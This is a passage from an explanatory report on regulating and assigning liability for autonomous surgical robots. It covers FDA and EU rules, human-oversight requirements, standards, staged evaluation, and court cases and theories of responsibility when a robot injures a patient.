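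Safety could drift in the same way. Suppose each new version caused 10% more serious injuries than its predecessor, but its tests were too small to detect the increase. After five such changes, the injury rate would be 61% higher (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), rising from 0.3% of operations to about 0.48%, even though each version had looked acceptable when compared with the one before.

FDA reviewers can stop this at any step by asking for clinical data or refusing to accept the predicate, but there is no fixed point at which they must. Lee and colleagues suggest that levels of autonomy could help define equivalence. A simple version would bar a robot from using a less autonomous one as its predicate. But companies would then have an incentive to describe a Level 4 robot as Level 3, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

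### What the FDA has written about autonomy

The FDA's official term, "robotically-assisted surgical device", describes a machine that a surgeon controls. In *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a notice for an early public workshop, the FDA put these devices in class II and said they let a surgeon use computers and robotics "to control and move surgical instruments".

In September 2026, the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance for companies that want to sell surgical robots. Its topics include delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument, control of the instrument's position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training, according to Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026). This appears to be the FDA's first formal guidance on surgical robots, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a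 blog post by Medmarc, which insures device makers.

Medmarc also reports that the draft excludes autonomous robots, though the FDA thinks some of the advice may be relevant to them. The boundary is unclear in Medmarc's account because the draft includes systems under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision". A surgeon supervises a bone-milling robot without controlling it, so its manufacturer might not know whether the guidance applies.

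The FDA scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on autonomous robots and robots that surgeons operate remotely. According to FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the aim is to learn from manufacturers, clinicians and patients how to evaluate benefits and risks. The agenda included terminology, which suggests that the agency is at an early stage of this work. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include guidance on AI and surgical robots.

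Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a US federal agency that funds health research, will spend up to $175.3 million over five years on autonomous robots, including some that would treat strokes from inside blood vessels. These robots could be ready for trials before the FDA has said what the trials should measure.

### Software that changes after approval

Engineers will want to retrain a learned policy, which raises a further problem. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software covers the whole life of a product, from training data to monitoring after sale. MedTech Dive reports that the final version was on a list of documents the agency might complete in fiscal 2026 if it had the resources.

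The FDA has already finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. A company describes future changes to its software in its original application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The plan has three parts. For a gallbladder robot whose maker wants to retrain it on more operations, they might contain the following:

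1. **The changes.** The company will retrain the policy on new recordings to improve dissection around fat. The robot will do the same operation on the same kinds of patient.
2. **The method.** The plan specifies the new data, the tests, the scores the new version must reach, and how the company will release the update or withdraw it.
3. **The effects.** The company assesses how each change could harm patients and how its tests would reveal the harm.

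The company could not use such a plan to extend the robot to emergency operations on badly inflamed gallbladders, since that would change its intended use. US law also limits predicate creep, because only the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, without later changes made under the plan, can serve as a predicate.

For a surgical policy, the plan should require the new version to perform the task on tissue or in a realistic simulator. If the required score instead measured how closely the robot matched recorded surgeons, the company could unknowingly release a more dangerous version, as the Seoul team's simulated appendix operations showed.

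In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments by 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. The paper's ideas would suit a surgical robot, but it may not apply to one, since it is debatable whether a control policy that generates movements counts as generative AI.

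The first idea is to rate a device's risk on two scales, one for how autonomously it acts, from giving information to full autonomy, and one for how severe the consequences would be if it were wrong. A Level 4 surgical robot would be near the top of both scales. The second idea is to assess the device somewhat as hospitals assess doctors, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by confirmation in clinical conditions.

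That confirmation can take forms other than a trial. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists options such as testing on old patient records and "shadow deployment", in which the software runs alongside clinicians. A gallbladder robot could do this by watching live operations and marking the duct without touching anything. This would be a good test of whether the robot recognises anatomy, but it would show little about how well it operates, because the tissue would be responding only to the surgeon's movements. A trial in patients would therefore still be necessary.

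The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This makes more sense for software that drafts advice than for a robot that cuts ducts, since a surgeon can't undo the injuries that monitoring detects. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that existing guidance already allows a similar trade-off but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. The whole approach may be some way off, since it would almost certainly require changes to the law, according to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026).

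### Devices and the practice of medicine

The FDA regulates products, while the states regulate medical practice by licensing doctors. Federal law forbids the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's decision to use a legally marketed device on a patient. If the agency approved a robot only for planned operations on mildly diseased gallbladders, a surgeon could still use it on a severely inflamed one. The FDA has had to issue warnings about unauthorised uses of surgical robots in cancer surgery, as Khanna and colleagues note, but a warning leaves the decision with the surgeon.

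The company could build the restriction into the robot, so that it would not start unless the patient met certain criteria. But this would block a choice that the law normally leaves to the surgeon, perhaps for a patient with no better option.

Autonomy makes it harder to separate regulating devices from regulating medical practice. A difficult cholecystectomy may require a medical judgement to leave part of the gallbladder behind because removing all of it would endanger the bile duct. Lee and colleagues report a concern that robots at Levels 4 and 5 might count as practising medicine, which would put them outside the FDA's usual role. Lee and colleagues therefore want medical societies to help evaluate such robots.

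The FDA has long approved implanted defibrillators, which detect a dangerous heart rhythm and decide to deliver a shock with no doctor present. It can approve them because the decision is narrow and testers can test the device on many examples of it. A gallbladder robot would face a wider range of decisions, and no US authority has the job of testing all of them. State medical boards examine people, and the FDA has not said how it would examine a machine's surgical judgement.

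### Two European laws for one robot

A surgical robot that uses AI falls under two laws in the European Union. The first is the Medical Device Regulation, which sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Private organisations called notified bodies check all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. Teleoperated surgical robots are usually in class IIb.

Greater autonomy could move a robot up a class. Rule 22 of the Regulation puts a treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient; its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. A Level 4 robot that identified the duct and then cut it would arguably qualify, and its maker would have to run a clinical investigation, with few exceptions. The United States has no equivalent rule that ties a surgical robot's class to what it decides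 for itself.

The second law is the AI Act, which treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs a notified body's approval. The maker must manage risks, control the quality of its training data, keep automatic logs, and show that the system is accurate and secure. One notified body can check compliance with both laws together. The Act also has its own version of a change control plan, which lets a learning system change without a new assessment if the maker specified the changes at the first one.

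Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight. The maker has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks and its degree of autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily;
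- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These requirements would rule out a surgical robot without human oversight, which leaves little room for Level 5 in its purest form, but they don't clearly rule out Level 4. Article 14 does not require the overseer to be a surgeon, to stand in the operating room or to watch only one robot. It also doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to take over. If a robot cuts a duct in half a second, a person may not be able to press even a well-designed stop button in time. Much depends on how notified bodies interpret "effectively".

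The high-risk rules will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. They were due to apply from August 2027, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the date. (The same amendments set a date of 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring.) Robots on sale before the rules apply will generally be exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

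The rules may also change before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would move medical devices into a different part of the AI Act, where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly. If the proposal becomes law, the requirements for human oversight of surgical robots in Europe will depend on later device rules.

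### The United Kingdom and China

The UK regulates surgical robots under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which do not classify them by autonomy. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service, makes the most specific demand for evidence. Mondaq's *The Rise Of Robot Assisted Surgery* describes NICE's three-year plan to collect evidence on 11 robotic systems, six for orthopaedics and five for soft tissue. The government has also announced national registries for robotic surgery. The plan covers robots that surgeons already use rather than greater autonomy, but a similar registry would help detect rare injuries caused by an autonomous robot.

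China's regulator places surgical navigation and control systems, which include surgical robots, in its highest risk class, so a teleoperated robot can face the strictest class of review in China and a middle one in the United States. Neither country classifies surgical robots by how much they do on their own.

### What the technical standards ask of a maker

Regulators rely heavily on standards written by engineers. A company that follows a recognised standard can use it as evidence of safety.

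ISO 14971 sets out how to manage the risks of any medical device. The maker lists the ways the device could cause harm, including through foreseeable misuse, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It compares these estimates with limits it set in advance, reduces the risks, and checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must keep revising the analysis as reports come in after sale.

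The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. A safer design comes first, protective measures such as alarms second, and warnings and training last. For a robot that might cut the wrong duct, a safer design could be scissors that physically cannot close until a surgeon has identified the duct. A protective measure could be an alarm that sounds when the software is uncertain. Telling the surgeon to watch carefully belongs in the last group, so a maker that relies mainly on supervision is using the weakest kind of protection in the ranking.

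ISO 14971 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could follow it properly and set different limits for bile duct injuries. Regulators can reject a limit that seems too lax, but the public has no common figure for judging the two robots.

IEC 80601-2-77 is the safety standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment. It adds to the general standard for medical electrical equipment, including requirements for how the robot works with the instruments and other devices attached to it. The manufacturer must identify the robot's essential performance, meaning the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk, and show that the robot maintains them or fails safely. For example, an arm might hold its position during a power cut.

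These requirements suit hazards that engineers can define in advance, such as electric shock, unwanted movement or a broken part. They do not include a test of whether software recognises a scarred artery. IEC/TR 60601-4-1 helps manufacturers describe a robot's autonomy in terms of four functions but does not set a level of performance for it.

### Evaluating a robot in stages

The IDEAL framework for evaluating new operations (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study) fills part of this gap. In 2024, an international group adapted it to surgical robots. The table applies its stages to the hypothetical gallbladder robot.

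| Stage | Purpose | For a gallbladder robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Preclinical | Test on models and animals | Operations on live pigs, including some with bleeding or unusual anatomy |
| 1. Idea | Treat the first patients | A few patients with normal anatomy; a surgeon approves every clip and cut |
| 2a. Development | Refine the device and report every change | Results listed separately for each software version |
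| 2b. Exploration | Extend to more hospitals; agree on technique, patients and measures | A settled software version; data on how quickly teams learn to take over |
| 3. Assessment | Compare with standard care, usually in a randomised trial | Robot against surgeons, with takeovers counted |
| 4. Long-term study | Look for rare or late harms | A registry of bile duct injuries by software version |

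The framework suits robots that use machine learning because engineers can change the software early on but are expected to have a stable version before the main comparison. It also makes companies' failures harder to hide, since researchers are supposed to report each change and each abandoned version.

However, IDEAL is voluntary, so a company can sell a robot as soon as a regulator permits it, even if the robot's evaluation has not reached stage 3. A regulator could make the later stages compulsory for Level 4 robots, for example by approving sales only to hospitals that enrol every patient in a registry.

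### The call for shared tests

*Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) describes a December 2025 meeting in Indianapolis where surgeons, engineers, companies and federal agencies discussed a proposed Center for AI and Robotic Excellence in medicine (CARE). The participants concluded that there is no standard definition of "machine surgical competence", and that without one, regulators can't easily certify robots or compare them. They called for shared datasets, testing facilities and benchmarks based on clinical needs.

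The participants expected robots to take on tasks with predictable geometry first, such as cutting bone, placing needles and suturing along a set path. They expected robots to handle soft-tissue dissection, control of bleeding and decisions during the operation only in the long term, and a Level 4 gallbladder robot would need to do all three.

Wachs is the proposed centre's inaugural director, and the report was partly meant to show that the country needs the centre. The discussion groups had 30 minutes for their questions, and 23 people answered the survey afterwards. The report therefore records what interested specialists think and provides no new evidence about robots. But the gap it describes is real, since laboratories have so far tested autonomous robots on different tasks and tissues, using different measures.

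A shared test for gallbladder robots might use the same simulated patients and prepared organs for every company. It would have to include arteries that cross the duct, heavy scarring and sudden bleeding. Some cases should stay secret, or companies will train their robots to pass the test. Simulation would be the cheapest way to include rare emergencies, but only if results in the simulator predict results in tissue. Regulators have not decided how much weight to give simulation. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA's draft guidance to address questions about animal testing and simulation, even for robots that surgeons control.

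### Requirements for a Level 4 robot

A company applying to sell a Level 4 surgical robot today would find detailed requirements for the machinery but hardly any for surgical judgement.

| Subject | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and mechanical safety | IEC standards | Little that is specific to Level 4 |
| Risk management | ISO 14971 | A common limit for serious injuries |
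| Route to market | Premarket approval in the US; class III in the EU, arguably through Rule 22 | A US rule that links autonomy to a route |
| Evidence from patients | A clinical trial for most class III devices | An agreed comparison with surgeons and a required length of follow-up |
| Surgical judgement | Tests that the maker proposes and the regulator accepts | A shared test with difficult anatomy and complications |
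| Human oversight | Article 14 in the EU, from August 2028 unless the law changes; conditions of use in the US | A maximum takeover time, and rules on where the supervisor must be and how many robots one person may watch |
| Software updates | Change control plans | Standard tests for a retrained surgical policy |
| Monitoring after sale | Injury reports; studies that regulators can order | Compulsory records of every operation and takeover |

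Regulators can fill many of these gaps case by case, by negotiating tests with the first company that applies. This has an advantage over fixed rules, which might test for the wrong things if they were written before anyone had built the robot. But the first company would help set the standard for its own product, and competitors could rely on the same standard through the 510(k) route.

Of the missing rules, those on oversight are the most urgent because they would determine how much independence the robot actually gets. Without them, one hospital could keep a surgeon at the console while another had one surgeon watch four operating rooms, and both could claim to be using the same approved machine under human supervision.

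## Who answers for harm when no surgeon held the instruments?

Suppose a robot is removing a gallbladder while a surgeon watches. The robot marks a tube on the screen as the gallbladder's duct, waits five seconds for an objection, then clips and cuts the tube, which is actually the main bile duct. A few days later the patient turns yellow, and a specialist has to operate to repair the damage. The robot's maker had updated the software that recognises ducts a month before the first operation.

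Khanna and colleagues ask whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon would be responsible for an autonomous robot's error. There may be no single answer, because people who demand accountability want at least four different things:

1. an explanation of what happened;
2. compensation for the patient;
3. blame or discipline for anyone who acted badly;
4. changes that prevent a repeat.

A patient can get one of these without the others. An insurer could pay for the repair without anyone finding out why the robot chose the wrong duct. A medical board could suspend the surgeon while the same software stayed in use at hundreds of other hospitals.

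### Finding out what happened

Because the surgeon didn't choose the duct, much of the explanation has to come from the robot's data. Investigators could test several possible causes with the recording and both software versions.

| What the investigators find | Where it points |
|---|---|
| On the same images, the old version marks the right duct and the new one doesn't | The maker's update |
| Both versions mark the wrong duct | The original design, or the choice of this patient for the robot |
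| The software marked the right duct, but the clip landed elsewhere | A mechanical fault or poor maintenance |
| The surgeon objected in time, but the robot carried on | The stop control |
| The surgeon was watching another robot | The hospital's staffing, or the surgeon |

The maker holds most of this evidence, and the patient may have only a short operation note. If nobody preserves the data, the only fact all parties can establish is that the surgeon did not object.

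### Claims against the surgeon

In a malpractice claim, the patient has to prove that the surgeon fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done in the same situation, and in the United States the patient usually needs an expert to testify about it. An expert's mistake can undermine the claim, as the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes in *Nadel v. United States*. Joseph Nadel's expert thought that hospital staff had misused a medical device, but he had misunderstood another witness's testimony, and the trial court ruled against Nadel without a trial.

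If the patient sued the surgeon over the wrong duct, an expert would have to say what a competent supervisor would do with five seconds to check a marked tube on a screen. Few surgeons have experience of this, so there is no settled practice to compare hers with. If most surgeons would also have missed the error, she probably met the standard of care, and the patient would get no compensation from her. The patient might have a stronger claim over a decision she made without time pressure, such as using the robot on a badly inflamed gallbladder when the robot's approved conditions of use excluded such cases.

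A robot with a better record than surgeons would complicate such claims. A surgeon who overrode it and then injured the duct would have to justify the override, while one who let it continue could cite the robot's record in defense. Fear of lawsuits might therefore make surgeons slower to intervene, even when they should.

Courts have already dealt with a robot that cut by itself. About 10,000 patients in Germany had ROBODOC hip operations between 1994 and 2004, according to Caetano da Rosa's *Robodoc* (2007), and many who felt harmed went to court. *VI ZR 323/04* (2006), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, concerns a woman whose operation in 1995 took five and a half hours. The implant fitted exactly, but the operation injured a nerve, and she has had trouble with her leg and foot ever since. She sued the clinic, its medical director and the surgeon.

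The judges found no mistake in the decision to use the robot or in the operation, but they criticised how the doctors had obtained the patient's consent. Doctors who use a method that is still new must tell the patient plainly that it may carry unknown risks, and nobody had told her this. She still lost the case because her doctors had warned her about nerve damage, the harm she suffered, although they had described it as a risk of conventional surgery.

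The same reasoning could defeat the gallbladder patient's claim. Surgeons normally mention bile duct injury when they ask for consent to a cholecystectomy, so a hospital that didn't mention the robot's unknown risks might still escape liability for this known one. And an injured patient can't win malpractice damages if nobody was negligent.

### Claims against the hospital

A hospital can be liable for its own negligence as well as that of its employees. One of its own duties is to check that surgeons are competent to use its equipment. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), a Washington Supreme Court case about a 2008 prostate removal with a da Vinci robot, shows how little checking a hospital may do.

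The surgeon had done 80 to 100 open prostate removals, but only two with the robot, both under supervision. His hospital required only two supervised procedures, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons do not become confident with the robot until they have done 150 to 250 procedures.

His first unsupervised patient, Fred Taylor, was a poor candidate. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30, and Taylor's was 39. It also advised against operating on people with previous lower abdominal surgery, and Taylor had had three such operations. Because of Taylor's weight, the surgeon did not use the steep head-down tilt that the company said was necessary for safety. Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. He was left incontinent, could no longer walk without help, and died about four years later.

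The surgeon and the hospital settled, so the court did not have to decide what they owed. But the judges confirmed that a hospital owes its patients a duty of care independent of the surgeon's.

In the wrong-duct case, the patient's lawyers would ask what the hospital did in the month between the update and the operation. It could have tested the new version on recorded operations, told its surgeons what had changed, or made the robot wait for approval before each clip. If it did nothing, it would be harder to defend than the surgeon, who had five seconds to act. The lawyers would also ask whether the hospital had trained her to supervise and how many robots she was watching.

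However, the hospital would not automatically be liable for the robot's mistake. The law treats the robot as equipment, so the rule that makes an employer liable for a nurse's negligence may not apply.

### Claims against the maker

US product liability law allows claims over how a product was made, how it was designed or what warnings came with it. Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

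Roland Mracek sued Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot, over his prostate removal in 2005. He said that the robot had shown error messages during the operation and that a company representative had failed to get it working. His surgeon finished by laparoscopy. Mracek was later in hospital with bleeding, and had groin pain and erectile dysfunction. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), the Third Circuit ruled for Intuitive because there was no evidence that the breakdown had caused these problems. Mracek had no expert report, and his urologist had given no opinion on the cause.

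The gallbladder patient would have the opposite problem. Cutting the bile duct plainly caused the injury, but the robot showed no error message and moved as its software directed. The Third Circuit explained that under Pennsylvania law, a patient who can't identify a defect may infer one from a malfunction after ruling out misuse and other reasonable causes. The maker would reply that unusual anatomy or the surgeon's silence was a reasonable cause.

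The patient would probably need an expert in machine learning. In a case about a pistol that fired accidentally, the Third Circuit thought jurors could judge the cause without an expert, but a neural network is much harder to understand than a pistol.

### Whom the maker has to warn

A maker must also warn about its product's dangers. In most of the United States, it can meet this duty to the patient by warning the doctor, a rule known as the learned intermediary doctrine. The reasoning is that a doctor knows both the product and the patient, so can best decide what the patient needs to hear.

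In Fred Taylor's case, Intuitive argued that it had warned the surgeon and did not have to warn anyone else. A jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury should have heard that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot. The hospital decides which surgeons may use the machine, and it needs to know the risks to do that properly. The judges compared Intuitive to an aircraft maker that gives the manual to the pilots but not to the airline.

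A dissenting judge agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning, but thought only the hospital could sue over a failure to give one. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster considered it an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow.

For autonomous robots, the Washington rule makes more sense than the older one. Suppose the maker had emailed surgeons a warning that the new software sometimes confused the ducts in scarred patients. The warning would have been little help to a surgeon with five seconds to decide, but the hospital could have used it weeks earlier to keep those patients away from the robot.

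The Washington judges also allowed the jury to consider whether the surgeon's negligence was a superseding cause, a later act that cuts off the maker's liability. Intuitive had a fair argument, since the surgeon had ignored specific warnings. The maker of the gallbladder robot would have a weaker one, because a company that gives surgeons five seconds to object should expect that some won't object in time.

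Premarket approval, the FDA's strictest device review, could be a bigger obstacle for the patient. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this approval protects a device's maker from most state-law claims that the device should have been safer. Patients can still sue if the maker broke federal rules. Makers of devices cleared through the easier 510(k) process generally have no such protection. A patient injured by a Level 4 robot with premarket approval might therefore find it harder to win compensation than someone injured by a robot with 510(k) clearance.

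### What changes in Europe

The European Union has made claims against makers easier with its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Under the original wording, neither law covered products marketed on that day, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed that gap. Robots already in service stay under the 1985 rules, so a hospital may own some robots covered by the old rules and others covered by the new ones.

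If the new rules covered the gallbladder robot, they would help the patient in several ways:

- Software counts as a product, so the patient can claim over the update as well as the machine.
- The patient does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can take into account its ability to go on learning after sale.
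- Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that is easy to understand. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely. The court then presumes one, and the maker can try to rebut this.
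- The maker cannot escape by showing that the robot was safe when sold, if an update under the maker's control introduced the defect.
- The surgeon's failure to object does not reduce what the maker owes the patient.

It is less clear how much safety people are entitled to expect from a surgical robot. If this one injured ducts half as often as surgeons, its maker could argue that nobody should expect perfection. The patient could reply that the previous version would have marked the right duct. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, but a court would probably treat a decline in safety from one version to the next as evidence of a defect.

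The maker also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect at the time. This might excuse many faults in a learned policy, because engineers cannot list every image the policy will misread. It should not excuse a fault the company could have found by running both versions on the same recorded operations. Member states may remove the defence for particular product categories.

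The Directive does not cover claims that a surgeon or hospital was negligent. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants in those cases. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal included a rebuttable presumption that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm. It would also have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

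The Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official in October. Unless national law helps, a European patient will therefore have better legal tools against the robot's maker than against the hospital, even when the hospital's staffing was the main problem.

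### Whether anyone is to blame

A court can order compensation without finding anyone at fault. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to blame. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it, and a machine that learns from data can behave in ways neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that ordinary ideas of responsibility cannot close.

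Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a robot committed a war crime, its programmers could not have predicted the choice, its commander would not have made that choice, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer would be pointless. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical. His conclusion does not transfer easily to surgery, where the patient has agreed to the risk and doctors already accept that some injuries are nobody's fault.

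Critics reply that people make many choices before a machine makes any. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, rather than on how complex the technology is. In the wrong-duct case, engineers decided how to test the update, managers released it, the hospital adopted it, and a regulator may have accepted the plan for changing the software. None of them could have predicted this particular cut, but they could have predicted that a badly tested update would eventually injure someone, which is enough to blame them for carelessness.

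This is a good reply when somebody was careless. Suppose instead that the company had tested the update thoroughly and released it first to a few hospitals, and that the patient's anatomy was unlike anything in the data. Then nobody would deserve blame, but the same is true when rare anatomy misleads a careful surgeon. The problem is harder when 50 people each made a small mistake, because each can blame the others and no single mistake seems bad enough to punish.

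### When the supervisor takes the blame

The wrong person may also get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can end up taking the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

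A 2018 death in Arizona partly fits this pattern. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety management.

The surgeon in the wrong-duct case could easily become a moral crumple zone, because the patient knows her name, she was in the room, and it is easy to prove she said nothing. A fair inquiry would ask whether she had a realistic chance to see the error and enough time to stop it. If simulations showed that most surgeons fail to catch this error within five seconds, a medical board should not discipline her for missing it, though it might have good reason to if she had been answering messages.

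### Comparing the remedies

Lawsuits are a poor way to prevent injuries, partly because they usually start only after somebody has been hurt. According to Skadden's *Intuitive Surgical Wins Appeal in Personal Injury Class Action* (2017), a group of patients claimed that Intuitive's robot had sent metal debris to their brains, but an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not alleged an injury that Georgia law recognises. Patients who were operated on with the faulty duct software but not harmed would probably have no claim either, although recordings of their operations might show several near misses.

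Strict liability, no-fault compensation, compulsory insurance and data recorders each supply some kinds of accountability and leave out others.

| Remedy | Explanation | Compensation | Blame or discipline | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the maker | Only what comes out in court | Yes, after proof of a defect | No | Gives the maker a financial reason to correct faults |
| No-fault compensation | Little, unless the scheme investigates | Yes, without proof of fault | No | Only if somebody studies the claims |
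| Compulsory insurance | Little | Makes sure there is money to pay | No | Higher premiums for riskier robots |
| Data recorder | Yes | Only as evidence | Only as evidence | Yes, if somebody acts on the data |

Strict liability puts the cost of injuries on the company that can change the software. Suppose each bile duct injury costs $400,000, and a company's robots remove 100,000 gallbladders a year with an injury rate of 0.3%. If the company had to pay for every injury, it would owe $120 million a year, and halving the rate would save it $60 million. If a hospital that does 200 of these operations a year had to pay instead, halving the rate would save it only $120,000, and it could not rewrite the software.

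But strict liability can also penalise the safer option. Suppose surgeons injure the duct in 0.3% of operations, and a quarter of those injuries lead to compensation of $400,000 each. Compensation then costs $300 per operation. If a robot had half the injury rate but its maker had to pay for every injury, compensation would cost $600 per operation. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same compensation rule to robots and surgeons.

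Medtech Insight's *More Robots In The Operating Room Could Mean More Lawsuits In The Courtroom* reports that the law professor Frank Pasquale thinks strict liability is more appropriate than negligence when robots replace physicians entirely. But if strict liability applied only to full replacement, a company could avoid it by keeping a surgeon in the room with only five seconds to object. The rule should depend on how much control the surgeon actually has.

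No-fault compensation would suit the gallbladder patient, who needs money for treatment and has no way to investigate a neural network. New Zealand has a public scheme that pays for injuries caused by medical treatment without requiring proof of fault, and in return patients generally give up the right to sue for compensation. A separate commissioner handles complaints about care. The EU's revised Directive allows countries to use compensation schemes when nobody is liable under its rules or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money to fund them. If a scheme charged every robot maker the same fee, makers would lose much of their incentive to make robots safer, so the fee should rise with a robot's injury rate.

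Compulsory insurance helps most if a small company goes bankrupt after its only product has injured hundreds of people. It can also speed up payment. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker. Under a similar rule for surgery, the insurer would pay the patient while the companies argued about who was at fault. Insurers would struggle to set the first premiums, though, because they would have no injury data for a new robot.

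A data recorder doesn't compensate injured patients, but it makes the other remedies work better. A court order to disclose evidence is useless if the robot has overwritten the data, so the recorder should preserve it automatically after an injury. The hospital or an independent body should hold a copy so that the maker does not control the only one. The recorder should also capture what the surgeon could see, how long the warning lasted and whether the stop control worked. Without these details, the record might prove only that she failed to object, and not show whether she could have.

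Hospitals and makers may be reluctant to share recordings that a patient's lawyer could use against them. Air accident investigators face a similar problem and work separately from the courts that decide liability. A separate safety investigator for surgical robots could warn other hospitals about the duct software within days, long before any trial. The patient should still have access to the recording, because withholding it to improve prevention would make compensation harder to win.

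None of these remedies disciplines anyone. Medical boards can suspend the surgeon, but they have no power over the manager who approved the update. A regulator can act against the company, but that may not affect the manager. Requiring a named person at the company to sign off each update could reduce this imbalance. EU device law already requires makers to appoint someone responsible for regulatory compliance, so this would extend an existing duty.

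## Does better performance justify greater independence?

Liability rules decide who pays when a robot injures a patient, but not whether the robot should have been working alone. Suppose a large randomised trial had shown that a robot removes gallbladders with fewer serious injuries than surgeons. No soft-tissue robot has come close to such a result. If one did, many people would think that hospitals should obviously let it work with less supervision. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

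1. The robot lowers the expected harm of the operation.
2. Hospitals should offer patients the option with less expected harm.
3. Patients get this benefit only if the robot works more independently.
4. Hospitals should therefore give the robot more independence.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The premise about independence is the most doubtful, because a surgeon can supervise a robot that operates better than she does.

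### A gain on average

Expected harm depends on how likely each injury is and how bad it is. Somebody has to judge how bad, because a trial can count injuries but can't determine how much each one should matter. Imagine that a robot cut minor complications from 10% of patients to 5% but raised deaths from 0.05% to 0.1%. In 10,000 operations, 500 fewer patients would have a minor complication and five more would die. The robot would lower expected harm only if a death were less than 100 times as bad as a minor complication.

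A robot that outperforms human surgeons overall can still be worse for some patients. Suppose 10,000 people need their gallbladders removed, and 1,000 of them have severe inflammation.

| Patients | Number | Serious injuries if surgeons operate | Serious injuries if the robot operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little inflammation | 9,000 | 18 (0.2%) | 9 (0.1%) |
| Severe inflammation | 1,000 | 12 (1.2%) | 15 (1.5%) |
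| All | 10,000 | 30 (0.3%) | 24 (0.24%) |

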